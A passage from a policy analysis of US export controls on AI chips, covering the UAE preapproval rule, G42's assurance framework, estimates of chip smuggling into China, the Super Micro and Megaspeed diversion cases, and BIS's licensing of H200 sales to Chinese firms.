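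The critics also suspect that money influenced the decision. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks put the Trump family's share of the proceeds at about $187 million, citing public reporting. MGX then used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar, for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to the CNBC story reprinted as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Democrats on the House Oversight Committee have asked for a review of whether Tahnoon's stake influenced the decision to approve chip licenses.

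The reported facts show a financial tie between the President's family and the man whose company benefited. None of these letters contains evidence that the tie caused the rule, and other explanations are plausible, because Tahnoon had been seeking chips since the Biden administration. The suspicion is still relevant to the choice between the two systems because, under the UAE rule, a political appointee can approve a company within a month without another department's agreement. A conflict of interest would therefore meet fewer obstacles than in ordinary license review.

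### The replies from Washington and Abu Dhabi

The White House has denied conflicts of interest. Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that he had not discussed restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the President's family. According to Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, he did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had.

The administration justifies the upgrade mostly by the UAE's conduct as an ally. The Hindustan Times version of the Journal's story reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its promise to match its domestic investment in AI infrastructure with investment in the United States.

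Fighting alongside the United States is good evidence that the Emirati government wants American protection, but weaker evidence about who rents computing power from G42. The investments may be valuable, but they do nothing to secure chips in Abu Dhabi. BIS also estimated that the wider license exceptions would eliminate only about 50 applications a year and $950 in costs.

G42's reply is more specific. In February 2026 the company announced an "assurance framework" to show American officials how it uses their country's chips. According to G42, the framework has three parts:

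1. A secure area for American chips, which G42 calls the Regulated Technology Environment. It includes controls on entry and logins, staff screening, activity logs, and separation from other systems.
2. A "common operating picture" that would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and what they are doing.
3. Cryptographic tracking of the work the chips perform, down to individual tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process.

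Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee. Combs (2026) quotes him in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI security* as saying it could give American policymakers "total transparency". Helberg also called it voluntary, so the government may have difficulty enforcing it.

The three parts are at different stages. In March 2026 the United States acknowledged that the secure area was operating and called it a gold standard. But G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy has since said that G42 is piloting it. G42 said it intended to deploy the token tracking.

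Even if token tracking worked perfectly, it would not show whom a customer was working for. If a company registered in Abu Dhabi used a tenth of a data center in May, G42 would still have to investigate who owned and paid for the account to find out whether the company was working for a Chinese AI developer. The company that keeps the records also has a commercial interest in what they show, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that they were complete.

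### What tough monitoring would require

The think tank FDD (2025) has called for stringent physical and cyber safeguards on technology transfers to the UAE and a stronger intelligence review. It also suggested that the administration consider suspending transfers in the meantime. The abandoned VEU programs show what detailed safeguards might look like. The table compares such measures with the July 2026 rule and with what G42 or the Emirati government has promised.

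| Measure | Required by the July 2026 rule? | Promised or done outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the recipient | Yes, for the ultimate consignee and end users | Not applicable |
| Limit on quantity | No | Nothing public |
| Vetting of distributors and shippers | No | Nothing public |
| Regular inventory reports to BIS | No | G42 plans a continuous view of its chips |
| Counts by US inspectors | No | The UAE promised oversight by both governments |
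| Proof of the chips' location | No | G42 plans location checks |
| Identification of remote users | No | The UAE promised customer checks; G42 plans to track use |
| Security of buildings, networks and staff | No | G42's secure area is operating |
| Audits by outsiders | No | The UAE promised them in 2025 |
| Limits on Chinese equipment and partners | No | G42 reportedly removed Huawei equipment |
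| Expiry date | Only for G42 and Core42 | Not applicable |

Emirati officials and G42 have accepted most of these measures in principle, as the right-hand column shows. BIS could have made them conditions of the listing, as it planned to do in its letters to VEU data centers. Because it did not, the United States would have no specific duty to enforce if G42 stopped reporting, and would have to threaten to remove it from the list or let its approval lapse. The American companies' approvals have no expiry date. They may need one less because US courts and regulators can reach them directly, but they too can rent out chips to customers whose identity they have misjudged.

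Inspections and customer checks are probably the most important omissions. An inspector who counts the servers can detect missing chips whatever the company has reported. Customer checks address remote use, which a count cannot reveal. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but the public rule doesn't give that officer a right to enter an Approved Entity's data center. It is also unclear whether BIS has enough people to carry out such checks.

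None of the programs anticipated that operators might report chips destroyed in a war. Iranian drones and missiles have struck data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since March. An operator could sell 500 chips and claim that an attack destroyed them. To check such a claim, officials would need the serial numbers of the chips in each building before the attack, and someone to examine the wreckage.

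### Saudi Arabia and the record so far

Saudi Arabia did not receive the UAE's upgrade, so Humain still needs licenses. BIS can see how many chips each application covers, refuse the application, or change the security terms if Humain's circumstances change. Humain has at least some of its chips and uses them for government services, according to the Just Security analysts. They expect Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the UAE's terms. If granted, those terms would apply to countries whose companies and ties to China differ from the UAE's.

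The comparison between G42 and Humain could become useful evidence. The two companies began with the same number of licensed chips and similar ambitions, but only one gained standing approval. The comparison is imperfect because the UAE has more data center construction underway and has faced closer scrutiny over China. Both companies' security terms are secret, so the public can't tell how much stricter Humain's are.

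So far, no approved Gulf buyer is publicly known to have diverted AI chips. Warren, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks identify no such case, and the Just Security analysts describe only a risk of diversion. The Financial Times allegation concerned a transfer of missile technology that predated G42's November 2025 license.

That clean record is some evidence of compliance, but it covers very little time and few chips. The UAE's ambassador confirmed delivery of the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips only in May 2026, and license-free sales began two months later. A company that wanted to cheat would also have had good reason to wait until after April 2027. Without published inspections or reports, the absence of a known case could mean that the chips are secure or that nobody outside the companies has looked closely enough to find a problem.

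## Where diversion has happened, and under which rules

The UAE's list is too new to show whether preapproval gives chips a route to China, but controlled chips had reached China in large numbers before the list existed. In the largest known cases, the seller treated the chips as going to a Southeast Asian company that could receive them without a license. No public case involves a preapproved buyer of AI chips, though no such buyers were publicly known until July 2026.

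### How many chips reached China

The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a median estimate that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. The group is 90% confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million, which would be about a fifth of China's computing power at the low end and more than half at the high end.

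Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It first collected public allegations that chips had left lawful supply chains or gone missing. These cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, since many were newer and faster models. It then discounted the allegations that might be false and scaled up the rest to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

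1. The Super Micro case involves 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them reached China, so the midpoint is about 106,000.
2. The Megaspeed case involves 111,000. Epoch AI assumes that between none and all of them did, so the midpoint is about 56,000.
3. The remaining cases add about 30,000, for a total of roughly 191,000.
4. Epoch AI assumes that such reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000.
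5. Dividing by the share of smuggling that comes to light gives the full amount.

| Share of smuggling that comes to light | H100-equivalents smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all these inputs together, gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, which nobody has measured. The group's median detection rate of 25% draws on rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Chip smuggling may be easier to detect than either, because servers are large and have serial numbers, or harder, because the evidence is in other countries.

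The second method starts with dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The resulting median was 700,000. The dealers' accounts are weak evidence, since a dealer may exaggerate and several may advertise the same chips.

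Other researchers have produced similar numbers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its median estimate of the smuggled chips' share of China's computing power for training AI models was 10%. Epoch AI compares its own total with one of 452,000 H100-equivalents, which combines CNAS's figure for 2024 with a projection for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. But these estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method of counting dealers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the other two probably did too.

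Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An importer in China has less reason to hide the goods than an exporter in Malaysia. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of the same mix of servers as in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may not have contained controlled chips, but the gap is large and covers only one route.

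The smuggled share of China's computing power depends on whether the total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would be about 24% of that total. Epoch AI left rented chips out of its own estimate because renting them was generally lawful.

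These estimates don't include which authorization the seller used, so finding out whether anyone exploited preapproval requires looking at individual cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and the two cases are at very different legal stages.

### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. One was a co-founder who sat on its board, one managed sales in Taiwan, and the third, Ting-Wei Sun, was a contractor. The company's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the company itself is not a defendant.

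According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company, which they call "Company-1", posed as the final user and sent servers on to customers in China through brokers. They allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but give no amount for other periods. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which would make the spring shipments about 16,000 chips.

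The only conviction so far is that of Sun, who pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what the other two defendants did, and they are presumed innocent.

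Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company important to Thailand's national AI effort, and reported that Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company (Quartz, 2026), and Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro.

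The sales went through without a license or a preapproval. BIS did not require a license for Thailand until November 2026, so a sale to a Thai company for its own use could go ahead without one. But if the seller's staff knew that the servers were going to China, as prosecutors allege, the sales needed a license. The alleged fraud was therefore a false claim that the sales did not need one.

An official reviewing the orders in advance would have had a good chance of noticing a problem. Epoch AI quotes the prosecutors' claim that Company-1 could not store or use the "massive quantities" of servers it was buying. A reviewer could have asked where the company would put $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Super Micro's compliance staff could have asked the same question, but prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives gave the staff false records.

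Super Micro did not audit the buyer's stock until August 2025, months after the spring shipments, and BIS did not inspect a warehouse until December. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators set out imitation servers both times. An inspector who only counts servers can be fooled, so inspectors would also have to confirm that the machines work and that their serial numbers are genuine. According to Epoch AI, BIS at some point put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1, but the public learned of the case only much later.

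### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business, is the largest case without any charges. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, from 2023 through November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's data centers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China because of this difference of about 50,000, but some or all of it could be chips in storage or in transit, or mistakes in either count. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 having reached China.

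Evidence from Indonesia is harder to interpret. In early 2026, the national police searched the premises of Megaspeed's Indonesian unit at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) cites one unnamed Indonesian official, who said that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed bought had probably gone through Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it then went to China. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's count, which found about 63% of the chips at Megaspeed's sites. Unless that count was badly wrong, the official was probably exaggerating or speaking about only some of the purchases.

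The authorities responded slowly. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarizes, gives these dates:

- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation.
- **May 2025:** It asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** US agents and Singaporean officials check the company on site, and Nvidia stops selling to it. The Justice Department later takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
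- **November 2026:** The departments publish this account, and BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after the on-site check. Nvidia's decision to stop selling did not bind other suppliers. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) cites shipping records, reviewed by Reuters, that show Megaspeed's Indonesian unit importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, some of it from a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. The article doesn't specify how much arrived after June 2025 or whether the later shipments contained controlled chips. If they did, an earlier Entity List entry would probably have stopped them, since it applies to every seller.

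BIS listed Megaspeed together with a Singapore unit of Alibaba and five other companies. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that the agency cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, which is a much lower standard than proof. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba has denied ever diverting restricted chips. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore is still investigating the company and six people, according to agency reports cited in Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

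The listing also drew criticism for being too narrow. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, noted that BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which would have covered more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that this matters little for the best chips, because a separate worldwide rule already covers them wherever they are made, though Megaspeed may still be able to get weaker ones.

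Megaspeed's sellers probably did not need licenses for most of the chips it bought, because Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia were not then on the list of countries where chip exports needed a license. However, if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, the sellers needed licenses all along. US officials are investigating who owns the company.

The Megaspeed case should worry defenders of preapproval more than Super Micro's. Company-1 allegedly had nowhere to put its servers, which a careful reviewer would have noticed. Megaspeed had real data centers with tens of thousands of chips, so it could have looked like a good candidate for standing approval. A quantity cap would have helped somewhat. If all 136,000 chips had the same mix of models as the missing ones, they would equal about 300,000 H100s, around three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a National VEU company hold in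 one country at the end of 2025. The rule's half-yearly inventories could also have exposed the gap if somebody had compared them with sellers' records, a comparison that Nvidia's count made possible here.

### Smaller prosecutions

The Commerce and Justice Departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Most of the other cases on Epoch AI's list are far smaller than Super Micro's, and the amount of proof varies.

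The company Hao Global accounts for 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Epoch AI took that number from a plea deal, which makes it more reliable than most figures in its list. Other allegations concern about 10,000 H100s linked to the company Aperia, 5,600 linked to a person named Li Ming and 1,600 linked to ALX Solutions.

In November 2025, prosecutors in a Florida case charged four men with sending Nvidia A100s, an older model, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S*, two shipments with 400 chips arrived between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped two more. Prosecutors said the men knew they needed licenses and never applied for any.

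Later in March 2026, in a case separate from the first Super Micro case, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Hong Kong national with plotting to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN, a trade publication, that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia has an interest in appearing vigilant, but if its account is right, a private seller's review blocked the sale, as a license review is supposed to do. Relying on sellers fails when the seller's own people take part in the diversion, as prosecutors allege they did at Super Micro.

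### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

Chinese companies may also have bought large numbers of chips openly, through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Epoch AI's estimate excludes these chips unless someone later moved them to China.

Sellers already needed licenses for these buyers, but BIS cast doubt on that when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the rule had moved the older requirement for the strongest chips into the section of the regulations that contained the new worldwide license requirement. A seller could reasonably have wondered whether the older requirement still applied, since it was now in the same paragraph as the one BIS had stopped enforcing. The weaker chips stayed under the old section, so the doubt was about the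 chips that Washington most wanted to keep from China.

On May 31, 2026, BIS answered that the license requirement had applied all along. Lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction. Some officials seem to have disagreed. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported their worry that Chinese firms had legally bought Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without licenses. A law firm's note on Mondaq agreed with BIS that such purchases needed licenses, but warned that the confusion might have led companies to break the rule by accident. BIS later confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement covers servers containing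 the chips as well as the chips.

The number of chips involved is very uncertain. *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, cited one unnamed person in the chip industry who estimated hundreds of thousands. If that is right, this gap could have supplied at least as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, since Blackwell chips are considerably faster than H100s. But Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter requiring licenses for such sales. AMD did not comment, according to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026).

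The two accounts can both be true. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, and a letter to Nvidia would not necessarily have told those companies that the requirement still applied. FDD cited a surge in purchase orders from Southeast Asia as a sign of a large breach, but that is weak evidence by itself because American and local companies were also building data centers there.

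BIS could easily have caught these sales in advance, because the license requirement depends on who owns the buyer, and an honest application from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would name Alibaba. Front companies are harder to recognize, but the guidance was mainly about subsidiaries that had no need to hide their ownership. BIS let data centers keep the chips they already had. McGuire also complained that BIS had not restored the extra checks that chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC had to make to ensure they were not producing AI chips for Chinese front companies.

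### Which authorization the sales used

The table below gives the authorization each sale appears to have relied on, judging by the buyer's stated location. Epoch AI's list doesn't record the authorization.

| Case and legal status | Place | Chips | Authorization relied on | Could advance review have caught it? | Could later checks have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: three people charged, one guilty plea | Southeast Asia, reportedly Thailand | About 80,000 bought; at least 16,000 allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 | None needed, on the false claim that the buyer was the end user | Probably, because the buyer allegedly had no room for the servers | Yes, but the known checks came after shipments to China |
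| Megaspeed: under investigation, no charges | Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia | Up to 50,000 missing | None needed, unless its ultimate parent was Chinese | Perhaps, by looking into its ownership | Yes; Nvidia's count exposed the gap |
| Hao Global: plea deal | Not given by Epoch AI | 1,776 | Not given by Epoch AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Florida case: four people charged | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 | None held; a license for China was required | Unclear, because nobody applied | Partly; officials stopped two of four shipments |
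| Second case of March 2026: three people charged | Thailand | None from Nvidia, by its account | None held; a license for China was required | Yes; Nvidia says its own checks stopped the sale | Not needed if Nvidia is right |
| Subsidiaries of Chinese companies: no charges in the sources | Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere | Unknown; one source estimates hundreds of thousands | None held; some sellers may have believed that none was needed | Yes, if the buyer named its parent | Yes, but BIS let data centers keep the chips |

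Most of the known leakage seems to have gone through countries where sellers needed no license. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list. If Megaspeed's missing chips have an innocent explanation, Super Micro would still account for about three quarters of the rest.

After May 15, 2025, the published regulations required a license for most of the world because the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, as the law firm Pillsbury emphasized, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the rule. For the later Super Micro and Megaspeed purchases, "none needed" therefore describes how BIS was treating such sales, not what the regulations required. Any seller who knew that the chips were bound for China needed a license regardless of the stated buyer, but in these countries only the seller checked that buyer.

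A license requirement for Thailand or Malaysia might not have kept all these chips out of China. Smugglers choose the easiest route, so some would have moved their orders to another country or applied for licenses with false documents. Southeast Asia was also buying many chips, so it would probably have had a large share of the smuggling even if licenses had no effect. A fair comparison would need the proportion of chips that went missing in licensed and in unlicensed countries, which nobody has published.

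### What the cases imply for preapproval

There is no public evidence that AI chip smugglers exploited preapproval. Critics would have a stronger argument if they said that smugglers exploited countries where the US government did not review sales beforehand, and that preapproval recreates this situation for the buyers on the list. BIS does not review G42's chip orders today, just as it did not review Company-1's.

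The similarity is only partial, because a preapproved buyer has had some vetting and Company-1 had not. In each of the three largest cases, the suspected problem was the buyer itself, which allegedly had nowhere to put the servers, had unclear ownership, or belonged to a Chinese parent. Officials could have discovered all of this by examining the buyer once, without reviewing each order. An honest company that became dishonest after approval would be a stronger argument for reviewing every transaction, but there is no such example among the known AI chip cases.

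But the vetting would have to focus on physical facts. If Bloomberg's sources are right about OBON, Company-1 had a prominent role in Thailand's AI plans. The Data Center VEU relied partly on assurances from the host government, which such a company might have obtained easily. Estimating its power supply and visiting its data center would have been more useful.

The Super Micro case also suggests how a smuggler could exploit the unvetted middlemen in sales under the UAE list. A dishonest broker could claim to be buying for Core42, G42's cloud business, and give the seller false documents. Under a license, the seller can at least compare the order with the quantity BIS approved. The UAE list sets no quantity, so the seller would have to confirm the order with Core42 directly. A careful seller would do that, but the alleged Super Micro scheme depended on insiders who would not have checked.

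### How much the lack of known abuse is worth

Critics of preapproval can fairly discount the lack of diversion cases under it, because there was no known preapproved AI chip buyer until July 2026. The older program for factories in China is better evidence, since it ran for 18 years without a publicly known diversion. But its goods were mostly harder to move than servers, and GAO had found weak arrangements for inspecting its buyers.

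Epoch AI's detection rates give a rough idea of how little the absence of publicly known diversion proves. Suppose three preapproved buyers had diverted chips, and each had a 25% chance of being publicly exposed. The chance that none would be exposed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. It would be 73% if each had a 10% chance of exposure, and less than 1% if each had an 80% chance. The example is only illustrative, because the rates describe shares of smuggled chips, not numbers of companies. But it suggests that a clean record is strong evidence of compliance only if inspectors check often enough to catch most diversion.

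The same reply weakens the case for licensing. None of the cases above involves diversion of AI chips that BIS had licensed, but that could also be because nobody checked. There may also have been too few licensed chips to attract much smuggling, since most of the large foreign buyers in 2024 and 2025 were in countries that didn't need licenses. BIS has since licensed some H200 sales to China itself, but those are lawful exports, not diversion.

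Investigations also take a long time. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and they charged the first defendants 29 months later. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and the public still doesn't know where the missing chips are. If a buyer on the UAE list began diverting chips when the list appeared in July 2026, and the case took as long as Super Micro's, prosecutors would announce charges around December 2028. G42's current approval expires 20 months before that unless BIS extends it.

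## How well BIS reviews licenses and checks chips after delivery

Ending preapproval would send more orders to BIS's licensing officers, while keeping it would leave more to the officials who visit data centers after the chips arrive. Most of the known diversion cases don't show how well BIS would have judged a license application, because nobody applied for one. The best evidence on the licensing officers comes from 2026, when they had to decide on sales to China itself.

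### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny any application to export a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. A rule BIS published on January 15 switched to case-by-case review for chips that were already on sale in the United States and had a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

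The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments that go straight from Taiwan to China and for shipments to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one in Singapore. The policy is limited this way partly because President Trump wanted the chips, which are assembled in Taiwan, to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

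The seller has to certify several things to get case-by-case review. The table shows where the evidence for each comes from and how easily BIS could test it.

| What the seller certifies | Source of the evidence | How BIS could check |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance is within the limits | An independent US laboratory tests samples from each shipment | Easily, before export |
| Exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | The seller's order books | By examining the seller's records |
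| China's share is within the 50% cap | The seller's sales data | By examining the seller's records |
| No military, weapons-related or Entity List users, including remote ones | The seller and the buyer | With difficulty, once the chips are in China |
| The buyer screens its cloud customers and will not pass trained models to undisclosed users | The buyer | With difficulty, for the same reason |
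| The buyer's site is physically secure | The buyer's description | By visiting, if China permits it |

BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications but did not specify how. It can verify the chips and the American sales figures fairly well, but neither shows who will use the chips. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) warn that buyers can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide who benefits. They also point out that China blurs the line between civilian and military work, so even an honest description of a customer may not establish whether the chips will serve military work.

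The volume cap lets Nvidia send China and Macau at most half as much H200 computing power as it has delivered to American customers since the chip went on sale. If it had delivered 1.9 million H200s at home when it applied, it could send up to 950,000. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated the actual limit at just under a million, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The cap is based on all past deliveries, including chips that American companies have since retired, so it can only rise.

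### What the committee's records show

Export license records are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released information from Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell to China. He relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the committee publish license information when it finds that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

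According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the companies asked to send 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about 879,000, or 26%. The blog post Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports 21 approved applications, or about 42,000 chips each on average. That is four times the 10,000-chip order used as an example earlier, so individual review can also involve very large commitments.

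If Chinese companies had received all the approved chips, they would have gained more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so even stopping all smuggling would not have offset the gain.

The table combines figures for each buyer from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) with dates from *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) in RedState, a conservative news site.

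| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Chips approved by May 11, 2026 | Joined the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | No listing reported |
| DiDi | 99,780 | No listing reported |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |
| Others | About 358,000 | Not reported |

BIS cut the largest requests. HeadTopics' *US Approves Nvidia and AMD GPU Sales to Chinese Military-Linked Entities* reports that Nvidia asked to sell 610,000 chips to Alibaba and 508,000 to ByteDance, and that BIS refused to authorize some of these deals. Nvidia received approval for 75,000 chips to each company, or 12% and 15% of its requests. Some applications may still have been pending on May 11, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 2.5 million chips BIS formally denied.

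Nvidia could send 75,000 chips to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could send about as many to each of ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi. BIS may therefore have set a ceiling on each chipmaker's sales to each customer. It also had to apply the 50% cap, under which exporting 3.4 million chips would have required American sales of 6.8 million. BIS may have refused many applications because of these limits rather than judgments about the buyers.

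### "Low" risk in every application

The committee also found that every Nvidia and AMD application described the risk of diversion as "low". The sellers, not BIS, made that assessment, and because it was the same in every application, it couldn't help officials decide which ones to examine more closely.

One of these applications, from April 2026, sought 40,800 H200s for a Hong Kong company called New Century Lettall Data Service. Dhar, in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, reported that New Century's past owners included an investment firm controlled by the sister of a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed ten months earlier. RedState, citing research by The New York Times and Strider Technologies, adds that New Century's parent group owns 80% of a firm that makes parts for Chinese radar and missiles. Neither account shows that BIS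 approved the application, and Nvidia told Dhar that it "did not and will not" ship an H200 to New Century. The application is better evidence of careless screening by Nvidia than of a failure at BIS.

The companies that would install the chips are a bigger problem for BIS. Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix as companies that might build the chips into servers or data centers. According to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Business Times, New Matrix passed the Commerce Department's review. Reporters later found an empty shell at its listed address in Beijing, and the property managers had no record of the company. It was 17 months old, and its owners had ties to an investment fund that Washington blacklisted in 2024.

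Mast called both installers "fake companies". An empty office doesn't prove that, because a company can register at one address and work at another, and the reporters visited months after the approval. Still, BIS told sellers in its May 2025 guidance to watch for new customers with large orders and little online presence. An installer handles the servers before the buyer does, so it has a good opportunity to divert them.

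The license system at least recorded the installers' names, which allowed reporters and Congress to investigate them. Under the UAE list, a similar middleman could take part in a sale to G42 without appearing in BIS's files.

### Commerce's defense and the critics' reading

A Commerce spokesperson told Dhar that several agencies deliberate over licensing decisions and that the disclosure showed the department's openness with Congress. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the department also defended its H200 licensing by citing the January rule, which it said added significant national security requirements. Nvidia said its licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes, after a review of more than six months.

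Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon considers military. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* quotes him doubting that Commerce conducted any serious national security review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS had failed to enforce the rules.

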